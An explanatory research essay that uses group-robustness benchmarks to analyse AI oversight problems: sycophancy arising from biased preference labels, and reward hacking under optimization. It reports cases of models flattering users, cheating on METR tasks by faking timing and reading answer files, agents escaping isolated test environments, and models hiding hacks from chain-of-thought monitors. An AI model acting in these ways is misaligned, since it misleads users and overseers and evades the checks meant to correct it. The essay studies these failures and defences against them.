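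Ordinary training does surprisingly well on these benchmarks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine algorithms on seven datasets in a testbed called DomainBed, and found that carefully tuned ordinary training matched the best specialized methods. Models that are more accurate in distribution also tend to be more accurate out of distribution, a pattern that researchers call accuracy on the line. Formally, it holds for a set of models if there are numbers a and ε, with ε small, such that for every model f:

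| Φ⁻¹(acc_ID(f)) − a · Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD(f)) | ≤ ε

The function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that going from 98% to 99% counts for about eleven times as much as going from 50% to 51%. On this scale, the models lie close to a straight line. If the slope a is positive, models that are more accurate in distribution are also more accurate out of distribution. If a is negative, they are less accurate out of distribution, a pattern called accuracy on the inverse line.

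In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual upward slope appears because the spurious cue still works on the test data in most of these datasets, so a model that relies on it doesn't lose accuracy there. They call such a benchmark misspecified because it doesn't test what its users think it tests. Many researchers had taken the slope as a sign that spurious cues rarely do much harm in practice.

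Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with a model that learned to recognize collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. Doctors at another hospital presumably insert tubes too, so the model could easily score well on a test set from that hospital. It would still miss patients whose collapsed lungs had not yet been treated.

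An earlier workshop paper gives the condition for a useful test. Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, show that the link between cue and label has to reverse in the test data, or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise. A simple hypothetical model shows how weak that can be. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and give the classifier two measurements:

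intended feature: u = y + noise with variance 1

spurious cue: v = m·y + noise with variance 1/3

In the training data m is 1, and the most accurate rule is to take the sign of u + 3v. On test data this rule has accuracy Φ((1 + 3m)/2), while a rule that uses only u has accuracy Φ(1) for any m.

| Strength of the cue in the test data (m) | Intended feature only | Both measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 1, as in training | 84.1% | 97.7% |
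| 1/2 | 84.1% | 89.4% |
| 1/3 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0, no link to the label | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| −1, reversed | 84.1% | 15.9% |

The rule that relies on the cue still scores higher on the test when the cue has lost half its strength. The rule that ignores the cue scores higher only when m falls below a third. Above that point, a benchmark would rank the two rules in the wrong order for anyone who wants to know which one relies on the intended feature.

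Salaudeen and colleagues found that most of the leading datasets still show accuracy on the line. They recommend looking for datasets in which some outside event, such as a pandemic, has broken the usual correlations.

This criticism mostly doesn't apply to Waterbirds, because half of its test birds are on the wrong background and worst-group accuracy can isolate those conflict cases. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) similarly contrasts Waterbirds and CelebA, whose cues are simple and shift strongly, with DomainBed-style datasets, whose shifts are subtle and involve many features. It predicts that methods that use group information will do well on Waterbirds and CelebA and have more trouble with the DomainBed-style datasets. Waterbirds is therefore a clearer test than most, but also a rather easy one.

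### Failures hidden in an average

An average over the whole test set can hide many examples on which the cue has stopped working. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find those examples. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each one got right. OODSelect then searches for a subset of the out-of-distribution examples, of a given size, on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy tend to do worse. To avoid picking up a quirk of particular models, they tested each subset on models not used in the search.

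The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86 across the full chest X-ray test set, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 X-rays, more than three-quarters of the total. In Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photos from automatic cameras, the correlation was 0.89 on the full set and −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 photos. The size of the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or below varied a lot between datasets.

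| Dataset | Test examples | Largest subset with a negative correlation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 (tissue slides) | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (photographs, paintings and drawings) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

A search like this could just collect difficult or mislabelled examples. To check, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues looked at the examples that models most often got wrong and found a correlation near zero. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The result also held, with some change in strength, when the models used for the search had different architectures from those used for the test.

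The correlations show the direction of the effect but reveal little about its size. The chest X-rays can have a strong positive correlation overall only if, for every point better models lose on the large subset, they gain more than three on the remaining quarter. The loss on any one X-ray may therefore be small. It still matters which patients are affected, and here the models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs.

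Some researchers argue that a correlation which holds across the whole test set isn't spurious, and that a model is right to use it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues reply that relying on such a correlation can still harm the people for whom it fails. For oversight, their argument seems stronger, because a sycophantic assistant can have a good average score and still fail every user who is wrong.

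Finding a subset also doesn't reveal the cue. The researchers asked AI models to describe what set the selected pictures apart. The answers included "motion blur" and "extreme weather conditions", but they weren't consistent or robust. The researchers add that people may not be able to perceive some of the features. Overseers could face the same difficulty if they knew their judgements were failing somewhere but couldn't describe the pattern.

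### Measuring K without the right answers

Choosing a method for an oversight problem by its nearest benchmark first requires measuring K on that problem. This takes group labels, to train the reweighted network and identify the worst group, and correct answers for the examples in that group. An overseer may have neither. When Bell and colleagues randomly changed some of the group labels in Waterbirds, K became less able to detect the spurious cue, and an overseer's labeling mistakes are unlikely to be random.

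Using the overseer's own labels could give false reassurance. If the person labelling Waterbirds had judged every picture by its background, two of the four groups would be empty. Both networks would learn the background and match the recorded labels, and K would be near zero, as if there were no spurious cue. OODSelect would fail in the same way, because it also scores answers against the recorded labels.

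An expert could check a few hundred examples and measure K on those. But the reweighted network also needs correctly labelled conflict cases in its training data, and an overseer who had enough of those could train the system on them directly. K also doesn't measure whether the training labels are right. Researchers treat the labels in all the benchmarks that Bell and colleagues compared as correct, so the benchmark with the closest K could still differ from the oversight problem in the most important respect, which is whether the labels are right.

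## Sycophancy and errors in the overseer's labels

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how this happened. The case is useful here because the feedback itself was probably part of the problem, unlike in Waterbirds.

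### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought the user feedback had probably added to the shift towards sycophancy, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

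OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the sycophantic update. Tests on fixed datasets generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process and released the update because those users had reacted well. Two days after the full release, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started the rollback the next day.

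OpenAI judges its A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. If users rate agreeable answers too highly, training on their ratings makes the model more agreeable, and this then looks like an improvement in the A/B test. Testing the model on new users doesn't reveal the problem if they also overrate agreeable answers.

A thumbs-up accurately records that someone liked an answer. It becomes a label error only when training treats it as evidence that the answer was good. OpenAI made much the same point in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter explanation, admitting that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither that explanation nor the longer one that followed gives any measurements, and because OpenAI released several changes together, we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data.

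### What raters prefer

Two years earlier, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had looked for a bias towards agreement in the data behind reward models. A reward model, which they call a preference model, learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and then scores answers during training. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons collected by Anthropic, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then fitted a simple model of the raters' choices:

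P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ)

Here φᵢ is +1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if there is no difference. The weight αᵢ measures how much raters cared about the feature, and σ turns the sum into a probability. This model predicted new comparisons with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. But no single feature changed the probability by more than about six points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

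This doesn't show what raters do when the user is wrong, so Sharma and colleagues ran a second experiment with 266 common misconceptions. Crowd-workers chose between an answer that agreed with the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. Each agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, which made it persuasive, and the workers could not look anything up. The workers tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing answer above even an explained correction 45% of the time.

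The crowd-workers did not hold these misconceptions themselves. Users who do, like the one who thinks antibiotics cure flu, are probably worse judges.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated valid from invalid user claims in three large sets of human comparisons. An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and scored each answer from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). Each figure below is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

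| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and in all three datasets the two answers were most often equally agreeable. In HH-RLHF, whose raters were crowd-workers acting as users, the preference nearly disappears on invalid moral claims. In Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on answers to their own questions, the preference is stronger on those claims than anywhere else in the table. Annotators for Community Alignment, a project designed to study diverse values, slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. So whether the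 labels on conflict cases are wrong depends a lot on who the raters are and what the researchers ask them to do.

The Chatbot Arena figure probably overstates the error, because a voter who prefers a gentle correction to a blunt one counts as preferring agreement, even though both answers are honest. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only inappropriate agreement, the preferred answers in Chatbot Arena were just slightly more likely to contain it.

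AI judges can make the same kind of error. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model on each of 20 such rubrics, and on each of 20 that favoured the opposite values. Models trained on the first set agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the second set. The difference is small, considering that the researchers had picked values likely to produce one.

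### Sycophancy that comes from earlier training

Models differ widely in how sycophantic they are. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 of them on 3,298 messages written to invite agreement, and the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate in every model, by 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a study in which asking "are you sure?" changed an average of 46% of answers across ten models. It also cites evidence that results can change substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion, so scores from different tests are hard to compare.

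Wrong labels in preference data may explain only a small part of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Before preference training, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. After that stage, the models' sycophancy scores on each of three tests were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points.

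This is good evidence that raters' choices were not the main cause in these models. However, larger models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so some of the raters' bias may have entered through those answers. The preference data also favored sycophancy, since the preferred answers scored higher on average than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy for all three models. But changing only the preference data would have left most of the problem in place.

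### Why agreement and length resemble a background

The case for using Waterbirds as a stand-in for sycophancy is nevertheless fairly strong. Agreement usually accompanies accuracy, as water usually accompanies waterbirds. Length is a similar cue, since longer answers often contain more useful detail. In open preference datasets, the longer answer is preferred 56% to 63% of the time, according to figures cited in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), and reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and reward. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) described length in group-robustness terms, as a spurious attribute that is hard to observe under ordinary training.

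There is also evidence that sycophantic assistants have learned the right answer, much as the networks trained on Waterbirds could recognize birds on a grey background. Sharma and colleagues picked 15 famous poems that each of five assistants could attribute correctly, then asked for an analysis of each poem while naming the wrong poet. The assistants frequently repeated the user's mistake.

The same seems to be partly true of the Claude 2 reward model. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant acknowledged the request. Using the reward model this way to choose answers produced less sycophancy than using the original, and required no new labels. If a model already has the knowledge and raters are mostly right, methods that make it rely less on a cue ought to help.

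### Removing a cue from a reward model

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Reward Hacking* by adding "Yes, you are right." to the start of the preferred answer with 80% probability and the rejected answer with 20% probability. They trained a reward model on these pairs, then trained an assistant on the reward model's scores. With an ordinary reward model, the assistant used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers on 92.7% of test questions.

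Their remedy adds a training penalty when answers with the phrase and answers without it get different distributions of rewards. This reduced the figure to 62.6% when the penalty was applied to all answers together, and to 19.8% when it was applied separately to preferred and rejected answers. The second version probably works better because most answers with the phrase were preferred. A good reward model should therefore score them higher on average, and the first version penalizes it for doing so. But the second version relies more on the raters' labels, because it uses them to divide the answers.

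*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require anyone to name the cue. It splits the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts, calculates the reward from one part, and trains the other to contain nothing that predicts the reward. The researchers planted "Sure, here is the response:" in HH-RLHF with the same 80% and 20% probabilities, and tested on pairs in which the phrase was equally likely to precede either answer. Planting the cue lowered a standard reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points and the factored model's by 1.7 points.

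Both papers present these experiments as tests of sycophancy, but a stock phrase is much easier to target than agreement. In the first experiment, the user always suggested the correct answer, so "Yes, you are right" was always true. Deleting the phrase also leaves the answer unchanged, whereas removing the agreement from "yes, antibiotics cure flu" would change what it says. Penalizing agreement itself would discourage an assistant from confirming true statements.

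The two methods would also respond differently to biased raters. The method that splits the representation keeps whatever it needs to predict human preferences. If raters prefer agreement even when the user is wrong, agreement helps predict their choices, so nothing in the method removes it. The penalty on a named cue is more promising here, at least in the version that compares all answers together, because it discourages reliance on the cue whatever the raters prefer. That could work well for length or formatting, which designers may be happy to ignore.

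Wang, Donoway and Murfet tried reweighting with naturally occurring cues. They trained a reward model based on Google's open model Gemma 2 9B and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark with known answers. RM-Bench presents each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in "Easy" pairs and the plainer style in "Hard" pairs, so the Hard pairs are conflict cases. In "Normal" pairs the styles match.

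The researchers estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would affect the model's error on each kind of test pair. They then chose weights that should make the model better on Hard pairs and worse on Easy ones, and retrained it with those weights.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| After reweighting | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |

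On Hard pairs, the ordinary model did worse than guessing. Reweighting raised the Hard score by 14 points, lowered the Easy score by 14, and barely changed the Normal score. This is roughly what we would expect if the model relied less on style but became no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The same weights also reduced the bias in a smaller and a larger Gemma model. Of these experiments, this is the closest to the work on Waterbirds. It succeeded without any new human preferences, but the researchers used RM-Bench's known answers to choose the weights.

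Simpler methods have had mixed results. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports that balancing the data by length weakened the link between length and reward but often reduced accuracy, and on one dataset the link remained strong. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) trains on ties (comparisons with no preferred answer) to reduce reliance on spurious features, but someone must still judge correctly that two answers are equally good. Removing one cue can also shift the problem to another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports that a length penalty made a model overconfident.

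### Reweighting when the labels are wrong

The earlier example of 950 ordinary cases and 50 conflict cases can be extended to an overseer who is wrong only some of the time. Here each case is a comparison of two answers, and in the conflicts the truthful answer is not the agreeable one. Let q be the fraction of conflicts in which the overseer prefers the agreeable answer, and let w be the weight that training gives each conflict. Every other comparison has a weight of 1. The weighted share of labels that each rule fits is:

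"prefer the truth": (950 + 50w(1 − q)) / (950 + 50w)

"prefer agreement": (950 + 50wq) / (950 + 50w)

A weight of 19 gives the 50 conflicts the same total weight as the other 950 comparisons.

| Overseer's labels on the 50 conflicts | Weight on each conflict | Fit of "prefer the truth" | Fit of "prefer agreement" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1 | 100% | 95% |
| All correct | 19 | 100% | 50% |
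| 40 favour agreement | 1 | 96% | 99% |
| 40 favour agreement | 19 | 60% | 90% |

With correct labels, reweighting increases the lead of the truthful rule from 5 points to 50. If the overseer prefers agreement in 40 of the 50 conflicts, the truthful rule starts 3 points behind and reweighting leaves it 30 points behind. Subtracting the second formula from the first shows why:

lead of "prefer the truth" = 50w(1 − 2q) / (950 + 50w)

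Changing w changes the size of the lead but never its sign, which depends only on whether the overseer is right in more than half of the conflicts. Setting w to zero, which ignores the conflicts, doesn't help much either, because both rules then fit every label, as in the coin game.

Worst-group accuracy computed from the overseer's labels is misleading here too. On the 50 conflicts, the agreeable rule scores 80% and the truthful rule 20%.

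Real preference data look better than the pessimistic assumption of 40 errors in 50. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest auditing such data by whether the user's claim is valid, then reweighting it so that pressure to agree isn't concentrated where users need correcting. The audit matters because reweighting can also increase sycophancy. A positive figure for invalid claims in their table corresponds roughly to q above one half. Giving more weight to invalid moral claims would probably reduce sycophancy with Community Alignment and increase it with Chatbot Arena. It would make little difference with HH-RLHF, where the raters were almost evenly split.

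The example also assumes that someone knows which comparisons are conflicts, perhaps from checking the users' claims. Researchers who build groups from the recorded label and the cue, as in Waterbirds, would get a different result. The 40 mistaken comparisons would join the large group in which the overseer chose the agreeable answer. The small group would contain only the 10 comparisons in which the overseer chose a correction, and giving those more weight would favour the truth.

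This works only if the overseer is usually right when choosing the less agreeable answer. Suppose the overseer also made careless mistakes on 2% of the other 950 comparisons. That would add 19 cases in which the overseer chose a false, less agreeable answer, and about two-thirds of the small group would then be errors. Giving that group extra weight would partly train the model to contradict people who are right.

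### A few labels from experts

Experts could relabel some of the conflict cases, and they wouldn't need to check many. If the overseer was wrong on 40 of the 50 conflicts, an expert who checked 20 of them at random would correct about 16. That would leave 26 right and 24 wrong, just enough for reweighting to favour the correct labels. Using only the expert's labels on conflicts would work better. This could also take few labels, since last-layer retraining on Waterbirds needed only 532 well-chosen pictures at a time.

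A result from Sharma and colleagues suggests how much correct labels could help. They told a model to be sycophantic and sampled 4,096 answers to each misconception. When the Claude 2 reward model selected the best answer, about 75% of the selected answers to the hardest misconceptions were sycophantic. An ideal judge that always preferred truthful answers reduced this to about 25%, presumably because some misconceptions had no truthful answer among the 4,096.

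Experts can supply such labels when they can check the user's claim, as with established medical facts or mathematics. The GPT-4o update was an easier case, because people without special knowledge noticed the problem within days of its release. Some OpenAI testers had already sensed that something was wrong, and after the rollback the company began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. The analogy with Waterbirds holds reasonably well for failures like this, because an overseer who knows what to look for can get trustworthy labels.

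Finding the conflicts may take more work than labelling them. If one comparison in 20 is a conflict, an expert would have to read about 400 random comparisons to find 20 conflicts. Starting with messages in which the user states an opinion would reduce the reading somewhat.

Expert labels are much harder to get for contested moral questions, on which experts disagree, and for claims about the user's private experience, which nobody else can check. They also become less reliable as the questions get harder. The crowd-workers made more mistakes on harder misconceptions, and experts would do well on many of those but will get other questions wrong. If an assistant knows more than any available expert, the experts may favour the same persuasive errors as everyone else, unless they have help judging its answers.

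Labels on easier questions might still be enough if a model that learned from them to prefer the truth kept doing so on questions too hard for the experts. Waterbirds can't test this, because the conflict cases in its validation set are no easier than those in its test set.

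## Reward hacking and optimization against the signal

In coding tasks, an automatic test can act as the overseer by checking whether a program works. The test applies the same rule to every program, so it may avoid the biases of human raters, but the rule can have gaps, and AI models have become good at finding them.

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, describes several cases of reward hacking in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one case, METR asked o3, an OpenAI model, to write a fast program. o3 wrote one that returned the correct answer the scoring system had already calculated. The program also interfered with the timing, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

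METR had tested its tasks on people and AI agents beforehand to make cheating hard. That seems to have been enough for people, since METR knows of only one instance of a person cheating in this way, despite a financial incentive to score well. But o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it cheated every time. METR suspects that being able to see the whole scoring function made cheating easier on RE-Bench, but those tasks may also have been harder.

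o3 often seemed to know what it was doing. METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the fast program fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. It also planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs when METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. This is a bit like the Waterbirds networks that could recognize a bird but went by the background. o3 apparently had the information it needed to tell a solution from a cheat, and its training hadn't made it use that information. METR's scores played no part in that training, so METR infers that cheating had paid off there and carried over to its tests.

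A year later, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The cheating made the model's capability hard to measure. METR measures capability by "time horizon", the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Waterbirds avoids this scoring problem because its images already have fixed labels.

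Cheating appears to be more common when tasks are hard. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents had cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking internal cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a primary cause was the models' attempts to cheat by looking up solutions. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

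### How optimization changes the data

Training a network on Waterbirds doesn't change the photographs in the dataset. But in reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it generates itself, so if the scoring overrates some kind of answer, that kind becomes more common.

Suppose 1% of a model's answers exploit a flaw in the scoring and get the top score, which no honest answer gets. Someone samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that it is an exploit is:

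P(exploit) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If 1% of a model's answers are exploits, the chance that a sample contains at least one is about 63% with 100 answers and more than 99.9% with 1,000. In a fixed dataset of answers from the same model, exploits would still make up 1%. The size of the flaw doesn't matter here, because choosing the highest-scoring answer selects an exploit whether it scores slightly or far above the best honest answer.

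Training can repeat this selection. Suppose the model writes four answers to each question, training keeps the highest-scoring one, and the model then produces exploits at the rate found among the kept answers. If p is the share of exploits among the answers written in one round, the share in the next is 1 − (1 − p)⁴.

| Rounds of training | Exploits in a fixed dataset | Exploits in the model's own answers |
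|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 14.9% |
| 3 | 1% | 47.4% |
| 4 | 1% | 92.4% |

If the scoring is correct for every honest answer, it is correct for about 99% of all answers at the start and fewer than 8% after four rounds, with no change to the scoring itself. An accuracy figure measured before training, even a worst-group figure, can therefore be badly out of date by the end. Optimization keeps adding weight to the cases that the overseer gets wrong, whereas in the earlier example of an overseer who favours agreement, a researcher had to choose how much weight to give the conflict cases.

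In real training, models change gradually, exploits may be hard to learn, and developers can stop when they notice something odd. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could eventually replace made-up numbers like these.

The general pattern does occur in practice, though. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face incident and found that complex cheating had become more frequent during the run. The cheating mostly involved searching for hidden files or evaluation code, inspecting system settings and probing the limits of the available tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more likely to behave similarly in the cybersecurity tests. In one case, an agent that was supposed to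 recreate a software package obtained the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward.

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Gao and colleagues that true reward degrades predictably as training against a reward model moves the trained model away from its starting point.

### Exploits that nobody has listed

Group-robustness methods usually depend on someone suspecting the spurious cue. Nobody could have chosen exploit labels for o3's runs on METR's tasks in advance, because METR had already tried to remove the exploits it could think of. The agent that copied the software package used a vulnerability that nobody had known about.

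JTT needs less of this knowledge, but it looks for conflict cases among a network's mistakes, whereas a successful exploit gets a high score. METR did nearly the opposite on RE-Bench and inspected runs with suspiciously high scores. That method can't work on most HCAST tasks, because scores stop at 1 and an honest success gets the same score as a fake one, so METR had another AI model read those runs and flag possible cheating. People then reviewed the runs that either method flagged.

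METR compared an AI monitor with a score check on RE-Bench runs by an older Claude model. Both methods found the same two cases of cheating. The monitor alone found two more, and the score check alone found one. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that either method by itself would miss a good deal of cheating, and METR says its totals may be significant underestimates. An agent can also make its score look less suspicious. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes a case, documented by METR, in which an agent accidentally saw the right answer and then widened its confidence interval so that its result wouldn't look too precise.

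Even a careful reviewer may not know how to label a run. In one METR task, o3 often wrote code to read an answer file that didn't exist. METR counted this as reward hacking, since training might have taught o3 to look for such files, but said it was unclear whether the attempt was cheating. METR also expects manual review to become less reliable as models improve, because telling a clever optimization from a cheat can require expert knowledge of the task.

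Repairing the scoring to remove one exploit may expose another. Suppose 1% of answers use one exploit and 0.2% use a second, the first scores higher than the second, and both score higher than every honest answer. A developer who keeps the best of n answers notices the first exploit and changes the scoring so that it gets nothing. Answers that use the second exploit now score highest.

| Answers sampled | First exploit chosen, before repair | Second exploit chosen, before repair | Second exploit chosen, after repair |
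|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 6.7% | 18.1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 86.5% |

The repair is worth making because, with 100 answers to choose from, it reduces the chance of choosing any exploit from about 70% to 18%. But with 1,000 answers, it mostly replaces one exploit with another. The developer had almost no chance of seeing the second exploit before the repair, because the first was chosen nearly every time. A dataset built from those choices would therefore contain many examples of the first exploit and almost none of the second.

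The agents in the Hugging Face incident responded similarly, but to a check that didn't exist. Most had already got the expected answer by cheating. But some had read about the test online, and the agents came to believe that the grader also checked whether they had found the answer in the intended way. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that they had a cheat for the whole test within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check, so the extra work didn't improve their scores.

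### Penalties for visible cheating

An obvious response is to have a monitor look for cheating during training and lower the reward when it finds any. METR warned in 2025 that this would discourage cheating somewhat but also reward cheating that the monitor can't detect. *CoT Monitoring*, by OpenAI researchers, reports that adding a monitor to the reward produced more capable and better aligned agents when optimization was light, but METR cited evidence that under strong optimization, models learn to get around the monitor.

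Google later came across an example by accident. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is one of the easier ways to catch them cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to this reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model.

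During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These figures can be combined if the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the features that suggest them. For every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 of them silent, there would be 126 by the end, about 46 of them silent. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while hacks that the model mentioned would have fallen by only a tenth, from 89 to 80. Anyone tracking the wording alone would have seen a large improvement while hacking got worse.

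In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the written reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at a roughly constant rate. This is decent evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacks less often, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra hacking, which might have increased anyway, as it did in OpenAI's training run. The size of the effect could also depend on the model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the Google figures and notes that Gemini models, even the weaker ones, are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what appears in their reasoning.

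The monitor systematically mislabeled hacks that the model didn't mention. These were about one in nine hacks at the start of training, so a fixed test set collected then would have made the monitor look fairly reliable. By the end, they were more than one in three. This can't happen in Waterbirds, because a classifier can't respond to a penalty by making the misleading backgrounds harder to see.

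METR prefers to use the monitor to find exploits and then repair the scoring, without punishing the model for what the monitor detects. New exploits may still appear, but training is less likely to teach the model to hide them. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said it found the model's rather open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI could detect such behaviour. METR would be more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.

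### Optimizing against a more robust reward model

The image benchmarks are better stand-ins when the signal comes from a reward model, because a reward model is a kind of classifier trained on a fixed set of human comparisons. If it relies on length or a confident tone, it has learned the kind of spurious cue these benchmarks test for. Researchers can try to remove that reliance before anyone optimizes against the model, which might prevent some exploits.

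Suppose a better reward model reduces the share of exploits in the earlier examples from 1% to 0.1%. The chance that the best of 100 answers is an exploit falls from 63% to under 10%, but with 1,000 answers it is back to 63%. With repeated training, the share of exploits after four rounds is 23% instead of 92%, but two more rounds raise it to 98%. A tenfold improvement therefore allows roughly ten times as much selection before exploits become as likely as before. That may be plenty for a developer who plans to stop early, and a method that removed an exploit completely would help even more.

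In a few experiments, researchers have made a reward model more robust and then optimized against it. The planted-phrase experiment by Wang, Zhao and colleagues is the most direct. The phrase began half the answers in their training comparisons, but the assistant trained against an ordinary reward model used it almost every time, so optimization greatly amplified the cue. The best version of their penalty made the phrase much less common. This is good evidence that robustness can survive optimization, at least for a cue that the researchers had planted and could name.

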